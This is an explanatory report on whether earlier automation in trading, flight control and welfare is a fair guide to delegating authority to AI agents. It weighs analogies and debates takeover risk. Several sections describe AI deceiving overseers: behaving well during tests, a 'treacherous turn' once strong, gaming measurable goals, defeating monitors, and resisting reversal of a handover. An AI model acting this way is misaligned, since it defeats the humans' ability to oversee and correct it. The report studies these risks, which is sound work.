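# How far earlier automation in trading, flight control and welfare is a guide to delegating authority to AI

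## What authority earlier machines were given, and how a comparison with AI is tested

Delegated authority is a system's power to act with real effect without a person approving each action first. Machines have had it for decades. Programs buy and sell shares, computers move the control surfaces of airliners, and government software has sent people demands for money that no official had checked. Companies and public bodies are now giving similar powers to artificial intelligence (AI), and people debating how far this should go often cite the older cases as precedents, some as a warning and others as reassurance. How much a precedent proves depends on what the older machine could do alone and whether the cause of what happened then is also present now.

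### The right to decide and influence over the decision

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, separates recommending an action from executing it. Permission to execute removes a chance to review the action beforehand, and it can change how fast the consequences arrive, how far they spread and whether anyone can undo them. By this standard, a program that stops a benefit payment holds delegated authority, while one that gives an official a fraud score does not. A program can hold this authority even if someone can withdraw it or reverse the action a day later.

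The line is clear enough on paper, but it misses a good deal of what happens in offices. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Their model has a principal (a boss) and an agent (here a human subordinate) who must choose among projects whose payoffs neither of them knows at the start. With some effort the principal learns the payoffs with probability E, and the agent learns them with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed agent proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. Her expected payoff is

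U = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the profit from her own preferred project, α is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the agent's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of her effort. The middle term covers the cases in which the agent has real authority and no formal authority at all, and they occur with probability (1 − E)·e. Suppose the principal looks properly into one case in ten, and the agent has a proposal ready in nine cases out of ten. The agent then settles 81 per cent of the cases, although every one of them carries the principal's signature.

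This can happen even to a diligent principal who has too many cases or too little time for each. Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a transfer of the right to decide in which the principal cannot overrule the agent. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for management decisions, applies the idea to software: a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. If anything, a principal who approves proposals unread has less protection with software than in the original model. In that model, an agent who has learned nothing prefers to admit it, because a bad project would hurt the agent too. A scoring program has no such stake and will produce a score for every file.

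The CJEU (2023), the European Union's highest court, ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under EU data protection law if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends the score to banks. A woman whom a bank had refused a loan asked SCHUFA for the data behind the refusal. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the elements of the calculation and their weights as a trade secret and said that its partners made the actual decisions. The court relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. It also reasoned that if calculating the score did not count as a decision, the agency would not have to explain it, and the bank could not do so because it generally does not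 have the information.

So a human signature does not show who made the decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a workable test, which counts approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and in practice override or escalate the recommendation. An explanation or a confidence score is not enough by itself, since such information has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines. It is still useful to distinguish practical influence from delegated authority, because the remedies differ. Limiting what a system may do removes delegated authority but does not reduce the influence of a recommendation that everybody follows.

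### Three precedents

Algorithmic trading is the clearest case. The *algorithmic trading* entry in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority covers trading in which a computer algorithm sets individual parameters of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price and in what quantity, with limited or no human intervention. A related legal text, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, adds that the system makes decisions "according to pre-determined parameters". People choose the strategy and those parameters, and they build controls meant to stop erroneous orders. The *Market Access Rule* guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, describes firms checking whether their controls would stop an erroneous order, such as a large order in a thinly traded security, and whether the hard blocks really trigger. People do not approve each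 order, and they did not do so in the Flash Crash of 2010 or in the trading that led to Knight Capital's losses in 2012.

Flight computers have more mixed authority. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) describes a civil aircraft's autopilot as carrying out certain tasks that pilots used to perform, while the pilots supervise it and must take over at once in abnormal situations it was not designed for. Other flight software can limit the pilots' control. In normal operation, the computers on Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft will not carry out a command that would exceed set limits of bank or speed, and on Boeing's 737 MAX a program could push the nose down without any command from the crew. Pilots still decide where to go and when to engage the autopilot, but engineers and certifying authorities settle the limits long before the flight.

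Some automated welfare systems have had delegated authority, and others practical influence. Australia's Robodebt scheme had full delegated authority, since it compared what benefit recipients had reported with averaged annual tax data and could raise a debt without an official checking the sum. The Dutch tax administration used a model that scored applications for childcare benefit and flagged the riskiest for officials to examine, so the model had practical influence, perhaps a great deal. In both countries people wrote the rules and heard objections afterwards, but a family that had already received a demand or lost a payment might reasonably have considered this weak human control.

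### What an AI agent can do, and five properties to compare

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment system. A person states the task in ordinary language, and the agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last, so nobody writes down the sequence of actions in advance. By late 2026, agents can also create further agents to help with a task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on such systems, points out that agents can do this at machine speed and in numbers that no person could review. It recommends setting in advance whether an agent may delegate, and within what scope.

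The boundary between automation and AI is not sharp. Xu and colleagues say that automation performs well-defined tasks by fixed rules and gives deterministic results, whereas AI-based systems can adapt to circumstances that their designers did not fully anticipate, with results that may not be deterministic. But their own article counts a trading algorithm that caused a flash crash among AI accidents, and they concede that some of the abilities they list for AI depended on technology that did not yet exist in 2021. Comparing particular properties is therefore safer than comparing labels, and five properties matter most in this debate.

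A narrow system handles one kind of task, with a fixed set of inputs and actions. An autopilot is narrow, unlike an agent that can browse the web, write programs and pay invoices. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, so an engineer can reproduce a fault on the ground. An adaptive system changes its behaviour with experience, whether through training, through memory or because a new version replaces the old one. An auditable system has rules and records that let an outsider find out why it made a given decision. A goal-directed system chooses actions by their expected effect on an outcome, and finds another way to reach that outcome when one is blocked. A thermostat pursues a goal only in a loose sense, because it does not look for another way to reach the set temperature if the boiler breaks.

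A system can have one of these properties without the others. A credit formula may return the same score every time, but customers cannot audit it if the company keeps the weights secret. An engineer can set up a language model to give identical answers to identical questions and still be no closer to explaining them. The claim that "AI is unpredictable, opaque and goal-seeking, so the old lessons are void" therefore combines at least three arguments, some of which may be better than others.

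### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy: a source is similar to a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. A fuller statement also lists the known differences between them. At most, the argument makes its conclusion plausible, meaning that there is some reason to believe it before anyone has tested it.

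Counting the similarities between earlier automation and AI does not show how good a guide one is to the other, because some similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. The same is true of differences. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was not unreasonable to think the other planets inhabited, since they orbit the sun as the earth does, take their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because too many properties that might matter were unknown.

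In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed two conditions that deal with this better. Her causal condition requires that the known similarities be causally connected, in the source, to the feature being carried over, and that there be no compelling reason to deny the same kind of connection in the target. Her no-essential-difference condition requires that nobody has shown that the target lacks the source's essential properties and causal relations. Physicists once reasoned about heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. A fluid is conserved as it flows, but heat turned out not to be, so on Hesse's view the analogy became unacceptable.

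Both conditions have met objections. The causal condition seems too strict for science in general. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and conjectured that metal points would attract lightning too, although he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this attraction. But the strict condition seems right for lessons about delegated authority. Anyone who draws such a lesson usually wants to act on it, for example by keeping people in practice or demanding certification, and a remedy aimed at a cause is of little use where that cause is absent.

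The objection to the other condition does require a correction. Hesse treated "essential" as a feature of the comparison as a whole, but what is essential varies with the inference. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. This is true, even though the difference between two dimensions and three is about as basic as a difference can be. The philosopher Paul Bartha's later test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, includes the correction by treating a difference as relevant if it affects the cause behind the lesson being drawn. To apply the test, one identifies the connection in the source that produces the feature, works out what that connection depends on, and checks whether the target is known to lack any of it.

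### One difference, two inferences

People might carry two lessons from autopilots to AI agents. The first is that people who rarely intervene lose the ability to do so. The second is that engineers can trace a fault to its code and fix it permanently. Both are assumed here, for the moment, to be true of autopilots.

| | Autopilot (source) | AI agent (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Does the routine work while a person supervises | Does the routine work while a person supervises |
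| Known difference | Engineers wrote the rules it follows | Training shaped most of its behaviour |
| Skill lesson | Supervisors lose practice, then skill | Still plausible |
| Repair lesson | Engineers find the faulty rule and change it | Loses its support |

People lose skills they don't practise, and automation takes away the practice by doing the work. A pilot's skills fade in this way whether the software follows written rules or learned ones, so the difference in the table, though real, doesn't affect the lesson about skill.

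The repair record of autopilots is not evidence that AI agents can be repaired reliably. Engineers can fix an autopilot permanently because its behaviour follows from rules that someone wrote. They reproduce the fault by feeding in the same readings, find and change the rule responsible, and install the corrected version across the fleet. An AI agent's behaviour comes largely from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, so there may be no faulty rule to find. The same request can produce the fault on one run and not on the next. Further training to remove the fault may alter other behaviour, and the next version may bring it back. Developers may still find ways to repair agents reliably, but they will need evidence from agents to show it.

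The analogy with earlier automation still gives a reason to expect that people who supervise AI agents will lose skill, but it does not prove that they will. Only observing those people can show how much skill they lose. The analogy might also be weaker where an agent does work that no person could ever do, because there is no skill to lose and the worry has to take another form.

Debates on AI policy are rarely this careful. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, among them a tool, a brain and a weapon, and warns that an analogy chosen without reflection can overlook a key trait of AI or suggest one it does not have. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology and found several uses for the comparison that do not require the two technologies to be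 closely similar. One is to show that a policy that worked for nuclear technology is unlikely to work for AI.

People have drawn three conclusions from earlier automation in trading, flight control and welfare. Some think advanced AI differs too much from the older machines for their history to guide us. They have to show that the differences affect the causes of what happened in the earlier cases, not just surface features. Others expect authority to pass to machines in small steps that nobody treats as a decision to give up control. They think this has happened before and will happen again with AI, faster and less visibly. A third group thinks the older cases show that people can keep delegated authority within bounds if they have limits, tests and a way to take the authority back.

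## The view that advanced AI differs too much for the precedents to guide us

The best-known statement of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than humanity, would kill everyone if companies built it by anything like present methods. The online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a page titled *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, whose answer begins with "Yes".

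Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI might be easier to manage than a nuclear power plant in two respects, but they expect little from either. The first is that AI could help with alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would already have to be very capable and very well aligned, and that researchers have no good way to judge the solutions it offered. The second is that people who fully understood the AI they were building could choose a great deal about how it thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody is anywhere near the necessary understanding.

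But they also list ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, and they do not copy themselves, improve themselves or make plans. Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it. World leaders fear nuclear war and work to avoid it. A laboratory that makes one bomb cannot deploy 100,000 copies a week later.

The list is less persuasive when AI is compared with trading programs, autopilots and benefit systems. Trading programs are also as easy to copy as any other file, and competing firms also built them for profit without much fear of the consequences. Two contrasts still hold, because nobody has a science that predicts what a new AI will do, and the AI might make plans of its own. The *If Anyone Builds It* page also reaches a milder conclusion than its first word suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares write that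 analogies exist, "but they only apply in narrow ways". That leaves open which lessons fail and why.

### Six differences and the lessons at stake

People who hold this view usually say that advanced AI, unlike earlier automation, is general, trained, variable, opaque, goal-directed and able to model the people who oversee it.

Engineers of earlier automation could list what might go wrong before a system went into service, but this lesson may not hold for general-purpose AI. They can make such a list for an autopilot because it does a narrow job. In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes as a structured justification that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. A general-purpose AI agent has no single intended use, so its developers cannot be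 confident that their list of hazards is nearly complete.

Generality also changes who decides whether to adopt a system. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect caution to slow the use of AI where mistakes are costly. They had looked at about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behaviour, including crime and child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that those tools spread slowly because they took so much work to install. A hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis had to buy it, connect it to its records and train its staff, and could have said no at any stage. A doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anybody, and the reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.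 This is fair evidence that a general tool can spread despite an institution's caution, but weaker evidence about delegated authority, since these doctors were still making the decisions, at least formally.

AI is trained rather than written, which undermines the lesson about permanent repair, as the comparison with autopilots showed. It also makes AI harder to specify and test in the first place. With ordinary software, customers and engineers can agree on what a program should do and then test whether it does it. Developers of a large AI model choose its structure, data and training method, and find out afterwards much of what it can do. Users have sometimes discovered abilities months after release. Nor can anyone trace an odd behaviour by reading the training data. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training models, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take one person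 some 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute.

The difference between trained and written systems is real but partly a matter of degree. Some people conclude from it that AI is not software at all. Programmers have objected, with some justice, that this makes ordinary software sound much tidier than it is. Old bugs come back, tests contain mistakes, and some faults come from strange inputs or failing hardware rather than incorrect code, so permanent repair was never quite as dependable as the lesson assumes. Ordinary code also runs the AI model and can restrict what it does.

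Language models are hard to test because a small change to a request, such as a missing capital letter or an added question mark, can alter the answer, and few requests in real use will exactly match one that the testers tried. This is true even when developers make a model deterministic, so the usual contrast between deterministic older systems and non-deterministic AI is weak. Engineers who test an autopilot at two speeds learn something about the speeds in between, because they know the equations that connect them. They have no such equations for predicting which requests a language model will treat alike. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a model's behaviour also depends strongly on its prompts, its tools and the documents it retrieves, so good results in one product may not hold in another. But the same paper grants that traditional safety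 cases already deal with probabilistic risk, human operators and gradual drift, so randomness alone would not prevent their use for AI.

Too little variation can also be a problem. Engineers often make a machine reliable by duplicating its parts. If two independent parts each fail on one flight in 1,000, both will fail on about one flight in a million. Two copies of one AI model are not independent, because they have the same training and so the same weaknesses. An input that misleads one will probably mislead the other, so the rate at which both fail could stay close to one in 1,000. Combining different models helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

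Opacity limits what people can learn from accidents, because investigators compare what happened with what the designers expected, and this requires the designers to have had a theory. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky points out that even the Chernobyl reactor came with a written theory of why it should not explode. He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists or, more charitably, to nineteenth-century metallurgists, who recorded which recipes produced good alloys without understanding the crystals inside them. People made useful metals by recipe for a very long time, so the second comparison may be more favourable to AI developers than he intends, but a recipe gives little idea of how a new alloy will behave under a load that nobody has tried.

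Experience with older automation also suggests that limiting a system's actions will limit the harm it does. When a broker's controls block an erroneous order, an ordinary trading program does not try to place it another way. A goal-directed system might, and then blocking one action would no longer prevent the outcome. Its overseers would have to foresee every route to that outcome, which becomes harder as the system gets better at finding routes. Experiments would have to establish how far present AI agents behave this way.

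The lesson that a good record justifies trust may not hold for AI that can model its overseers. An autopilot does not behave better because an inspector is on board, so its test flights are a fair sample of its behaviour. Good results would be weaker evidence about a system that could recognise a test and had a reason to act differently in one. AI Futures Project applies this concern to the audits and monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. It thinks these controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they would hold against far more capable AI, much as a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service.

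Opacity and variability make mistakes harder to find. A system with goals and a model of its overseers could also work against the people looking for mistakes, a problem the designers of flight computers never had to solve. If true, this would be the view's strongest reason for not relying on the precedents, but it is also the hardest part of the view to check.

### The "one try" argument

Those who hold this view think the precedents mislead in one direction, by making delegation to AI look safer than it is. If the errors were random, people could reasonably use the precedents and allow a wide margin for error. In trading, flight and welfare, there were always people left to learn from the first failures. Markets reopened after the Flash Crash. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after two fatal crashes and Boeing changed its software, while Australia's government ended Robodebt and repaid money.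 Knight Capital did not last as an independent company, but other brokers could study what had gone wrong there. The lesson that people find faults through accidents and then correct them depends on someone being able to make the corrections, and a sufficiently capable AI might leave nobody able to do so.

Yudkowsky argues roughly as follows. At some level of capability, an AI that turned against people could kill them all or prevent them from changing it. Developers therefore have to work out their safety methods on weaker AIs, where people can survive a failed experiment. The methods must then work on the stronger AI, in conditions that no safe experiment has reproduced. If the methods fail, nobody will be able to improve them and try again.

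The two situations differ in what the AI could gain by misbehaving, as well as in scale. A weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not win. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online discussion of the book, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with someone thinking of making a man called Bob dictator of a country. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job. He would never face the choice that matters, which is whether to use an army against parliament.

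Yudkowsky denies that the argument implies that experiments on weaker AIs are worthless or that disaster must come overnight, though critics have often read it that way. His example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began in 1929 with the lessons of the First World War in mind. French commanders expected the Ardennes forest to hold up an invader for at least three days, long enough to bring up troops, but in 1940 the German army got through faster. France had experience to draw on, though some of it was misleading. The invasion was also gradual, in the sense that one battalion followed another, but France had no time to rebuild the line between battalions.

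A second example, the 1970s Mars lander Viking 1, shows that people cannot always send a correction. Its engineers designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another. A similar accident could disable an off switch or update channel for AI, even if the AI does not interfere with it.

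Yudkowsky can consistently cite Mars landers and fortresses while arguing that history is a poor guide, because he uses them to show how badly even well-understood projects can go. NASA knew the relevant physics and had tested its Mars Observer probe on the ground, yet lost the $813 million mission three days before it was due to enter orbit. If people understand AI much less well than NASA understood spaceflight, they should expect to do no better. This inference depends only on AI being at least as difficult as the earlier project, whereas anyone who takes reassurance from aviation must assume that AI is no more difficult than aircraft in the respects that made aircraft safe.

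However, having only one try makes failure more serious, not more likely. Viking 1 had only one chance to land, and it landed safely and worked for six years. The German army also had only one chance in the Ardennes. Yudkowsky's conclusion that disaster is probable also depends on the claim that nobody understands AI well enough to succeed the first time, and most of the disagreement is over that claim.

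A good safety record could mislead people about more advanced AI. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines decades in which AI runs trains, cars and military robots. Each time there are accidents, people respond with a more intelligent system, which has fewer of them. They conclude, with good data, that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". They then apply this rule to an AI that is capable enough to gain from behaving well only until it is strong. Bostrom calls the change in its behaviour a treacherous turn. The AI need not have deceived anyone earlier. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it might give excellent service for years, until it discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The story shows how a reasonable generalisation from automation could fail, but not how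 often that would happen.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject the argument's sharp division between before and after. They have a stake in the answer, because the essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company whose work, they say, critics accuse of endangering the world. They argue that cars and planes became safer because people built successive versions and corrected the problems that appeared in use. They expect many stages between an AI that anyone can switch off and one that could defeat humanity. Microsoft is already somewhere in the middle of that range, because it is hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way as cars and planes became safer, with no single solution to alignment.

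An alignment researcher in the *non-review* discussion argues that there will be many Bobs, each more capable than the last and with a more responsible job. It seems unlikely to the researcher that all of them would hide bad intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, so people would see failures of increasing size. People might explain these failures away, but then they would have "had many shots and missed them all". Another participant replies that correcting the failures people notice doesn't show that their monitoring would catch an AI with a real chance of taking over, because such a chance is hard to fake.

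Both sides accept that lessons from one generation of AI carry over to the next to some extent, but they disagree about how much, and whether it is enough at the last step. Continuous progress doesn't settle this, as the Ardennes example shows, and neither does the existence of a last step.

### Does the claim protect itself?

The sharpest criticism of this view comes from *But AI is Different*, by AgentMa (2026), a pseudonymous writer on an online forum. If someone points out that societies have kept coerced populations under control for thousands of years, defenders of the view can reply that those populations had human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence would be more alien and more capable. AgentMa thinks they can dismiss any precedent in this way. The hypothetical system belongs to no class of things that anyone has observed, its intelligence is assumed to overcome any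 obstacle a critic mentions, and its description is loose enough for it to differ in whatever way the argument requires. AgentMa calls this last move "disanalogy on demand". If no observation can count against a belief, people with the same facts may put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent and have no way to settle their disagreement.

AgentMa adds that arguments of this kind have a poor record. The factions of the Russian Revolution argued at length about the working class and the laws of history, but overlooked what economists now think matters more for development, such as dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even though they can consult the archives, and predicting a machine that does not exist ought to be harder.

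The objection applies more strongly to some of the six differences than to others. People can already test whether a small change of wording alters a model's answer, or whether a corrected fault returns, but they cannot test what a superintelligence would do about its monitors. Evidence for the observed differences is not enough to establish the imagined ones. The poor record of abstract prediction also weakens the optimists' case, because the claim that superintelligence will be manageable, as earlier technologies were, is also a prediction about a machine nobody has seen.

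A reader called Vivek S, replying to AgentMa, accepts that the history of technology is a good guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI, but not to whether AI will be able to do all human mental work. Electricity and television never did all that work, but nobody had a plausible account of how they could, whereas there is one for AI. In Vivek S's view, past technologies offer no useful data on such questions, so people can only reason from concepts. Vivek S doesn't think this reasoning is especially reliable either, and recommends humility in both directions.

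*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) goes further and directs the charge back at those who make it. It argues that if past continuity were enough to show that AI will bring no sharp break, the same reasoning, taken to its limit, would prove that no change can ever be greater than all earlier ones. The essay's best example is the chess master David Levy, who bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. In 1996 Levy predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat the computer Deep Blue by six games to none. Kasparov won 4–2 that year and lost the rematch in 1997. Predictions based on past human victories had been right for decades, but those victories gave no warning of when the predictions would fail.

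AI Futures Project makes a similar case using the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described one camp that extrapolated the growth in cases and another that relied on how seldom very bad scenarios come true. The first camp was right. One success proves little, and the reply mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as a possible counterexample. But the people who worried about Covid had rising case numbers as well as a concept, and a few more weeks of data would have shown whether they were wrong. Anyone who claims that AI is different needs similarly testable evidence.

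### What would make the claim testable

Barnett and colleagues say that a theory about future AI should also make predictions about the systems that come before it, which is a reasonable minimum. Anyone who thinks AI differs too much for a lesson to apply should therefore name the difference and the lesson, explain how one undermines the other, and predict what will go wrong. For the lesson about repair, researchers could collect faults that developers have corrected in one AI model and count how many return when users reword their requests or when the next version comes out. They could do the same for corrected faults in ordinary programs, whose bugs also return. If the rates were similar, the difference between training a model and writing a program would matter much less to this lesson than people suppose.

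Researchers could also test the disputed question of how much carries over between generations of models. They could settle on a monitoring method with one model, then apply it unchanged to a more capable one. Before the second test, each side of the dispute would write down how many violations it expects the method to miss. One round would prove little, since a method can fail for mundane reasons, but several would show whether performance declines gradually, collapses or holds steady as capability grows. The alignment researcher in the *non-review* discussion proposes something similar when he recommends studying which alignment methods scale.

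In the same discussion, someone sympathetic to Yudkowsky and Soares says either of two results would change their expectations. The first is that models fail almost none of the safety tests within their abilities, without lying in their written reasoning or deleting a user's code. The second is that researchers completely explain the workings of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by present standards. Another participant warns that once researchers aim for zero failures, any fall in the failure rate will look like progress. The first participant admits that even success would probably not change their overall view, because other problems would remain. This admission gives some support to AgentMa's complaint.

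People who rely on the precedents should make the same kind of commitment. If they think developers will make AI safe the way engineers made aircraft safe, by correcting one version after another, they should say how many returning faults or missed violations would change their minds.

Nobody can safely test what an AI would do once it could really take control. Researchers could extrapolate from results on a series of weaker models, but Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement argues that any such extrapolation depends on an untested theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable.

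## The view that the same gradual handover will recur, faster and less visibly

People who hold this view worry less about what a superintelligence might do than about how ordinary organisations come to depend on machines. They think the older cases show authority passing to machines in small steps, and they expect AI to strengthen this process without fundamentally changing it. They attribute the handover mainly to the people and organisations that adopt a machine, so they can accept most of the differences on Yudkowsky and Soares's list and still take trading, flight control and welfare as the right guide.

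### From a small gain to a costly withdrawal

A handover starts when a manager lets a program make one kind of decision because it works faster or costs less, and the results look no worse. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to begin with emails and administrative tasks, go on to run projects and whole departments, and end up managing supply chains too large for any person to follow. Each extension saves time or money, so whoever approves it can give a sensible reason.

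Competition can push firms to delegate even when they would all earn more if none of them did. Suppose two brokers each earn £10 million a year while their staff check every order. If one stops checking, it earns £12 million and its slower rival earns £7 million. If both stop, neither has an advantage and both make more mistakes, so they earn £9 million each. Each broker earns more by stopping, whatever the other does, but both end up with less than if they had kept checking. With different numbers, delegation might make everyone richer, so the example shows only that this outcome is possible. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to armies, because a force that gave up automation while its enemies kept it would be outmatched.

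Welfare fits this part of the account less well. The Australian agency that sent Robodebt notices had no competitors, and the government adopted the scheme largely for the savings it expected. A tight budget can create some of the same pressure as competition, but a minister can resist it without risking bankruptcy as a firm might.

As the machine does more of the work, people lose the skill to do it themselves. An organisation can lose skill faster than its individual members do, because it stops hiring and training people for the job. The experienced staff retire, and their successors have only supervised the machine.

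Meanwhile, other people build things that depend on the automated system. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, so Boeing added a program that could push its nose down to make it handle much like the older planes. Airlines could then move their pilots to the MAX with little new training. When the program turned out to be dangerous, Boeing could not just delete it, because the plane's design and the pilots' training both depended on it.

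All this makes withdrawal more expensive. An organisation's fallback is the people, skills and procedures that could replace the system, and it shrinks when nobody uses it. Suppose that one year after automating, a benefits agency could return to human decisions for £2 million, because its caseworkers are still in the building. After five years it would have to recruit and train new ones, at a cost of £20 million. If the agency found a fault that does £10 million of harm, it would withdraw the machine after one year but keep it after five, even though the machine is no better. Hendrycks and colleagues call this dependence self-reinforcing, because once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up. They compare the result to a power grid that nobody can shut off without immense losses.

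People in modern cities can't do without electricity, but governments still regulate the grid and can replace the people who run it. Growing dependence therefore explains why people would keep a machine they dislike, but not why they would be unable to correct it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accordingly separates transferring authority from losing meaningful influence, and both from losing any realistic way to restore that influence, since each needs its own evidence.

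In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested how people might lose the ability to reverse a handover to AI. He imagined them delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". They would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Counting the AIs, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing it.

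### Why it might go faster

The claim that AI will speed up the handover combines claims about the number of tasks, the cost of deployment and the length of product cycles. Someone can give an AI agent a new kind of task by describing it, whereas a trading program cannot start paying pensions. Nobody has to commission a new system for each new task, which removes much of the delay between handovers.

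Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the argument about cost in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). The title is their name for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in all three. A person needs years of education before doing skilled work, but a company that has trained an AI model can run another copy wherever it has enough computers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to firms that give it up, as in the example of the brokers.

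Product cycles matter because approval of one version tends to carry over to the next. An airliner design stays in service for decades, and regulators examine changes to its flight software before airlines use them. AI companies replace their models within months. A firm that let one model answer customers' complaints may end up with a new model answering them, without anyone having decided whether the new one should.

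Hendrycks and colleagues add that automation, which used to advance bit by bit, may reach whole sectors at once. Customers of a firm that automates badly can usually switch to one that still has experienced staff, but not if the whole industry has automated in the same two years.

Speed is dangerous only in relation to the speed at which people can respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses this as a gap

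G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences at time t, and C_control(t) is the capacity of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt it. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens. Nobody has agreed units for either quantity, and a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, while a constant one may already be unsafe. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that evidence about the speed of AI alone settles nothing.

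New products don't transfer authority by themselves either. A company could adopt three new models in a year and never allow any of them to pay an invoice. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect organisations to extend its authority far more slowly than developers improve it. The case for "faster" so far rests on a good argument that the handover could speed up, not on measurements showing that it has.

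### Why people might not notice

A pilot can see whether the autopilot is on, but an office that uses AI for drafting, sorting and recommending has no such indicator. Several apparent signs of good management can also hide how much authority has moved to the AI.

Good average results can make the handover harder to notice. An agency that publishes only its error rate could have people deciding 90 per cent of its cases one year and 10 per cent the next, and report the same figure both times. If the figure improves, managers have even less reason to ask who is deciding.

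Fluent explanations can have a similar effect. An older credit program returned only a score, so anyone could see that it had given no reason. A language model can give a readable reason for every decision, whether or not that reason played any part in the decision. Someone who reads a sensible reason may well feel that she has checked the case.

Approval can also become nominal. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can lose most of her real authority simply because her workload grows. Suppose her subordinate again has a proposal ready in nine cases out of ten. If she goes from checking half the cases to checking one in 50, the share her subordinate settles rises from 45 to 88 per cent. She still signs every file, so an auditor who counted signatures would find no change.

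Christiano described an early version of the worry about concealment in his 2019 online essay *What failure looks like*. Machine learning lets people try a huge number of strategies and keep those that score well, so it helps most with goals they can measure easily and soon. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and persuading people is easier than helping them find out what is true. A police force judged by complaints and by how safe people felt could do very well by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

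Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and choose better measures. But as the system grows more complicated, they would need AI to repair the measures too, and they would judge that AI by some further measure. People would really be getting richer for a time, so intelligent observers could disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a moment when everyone recognised the failure.

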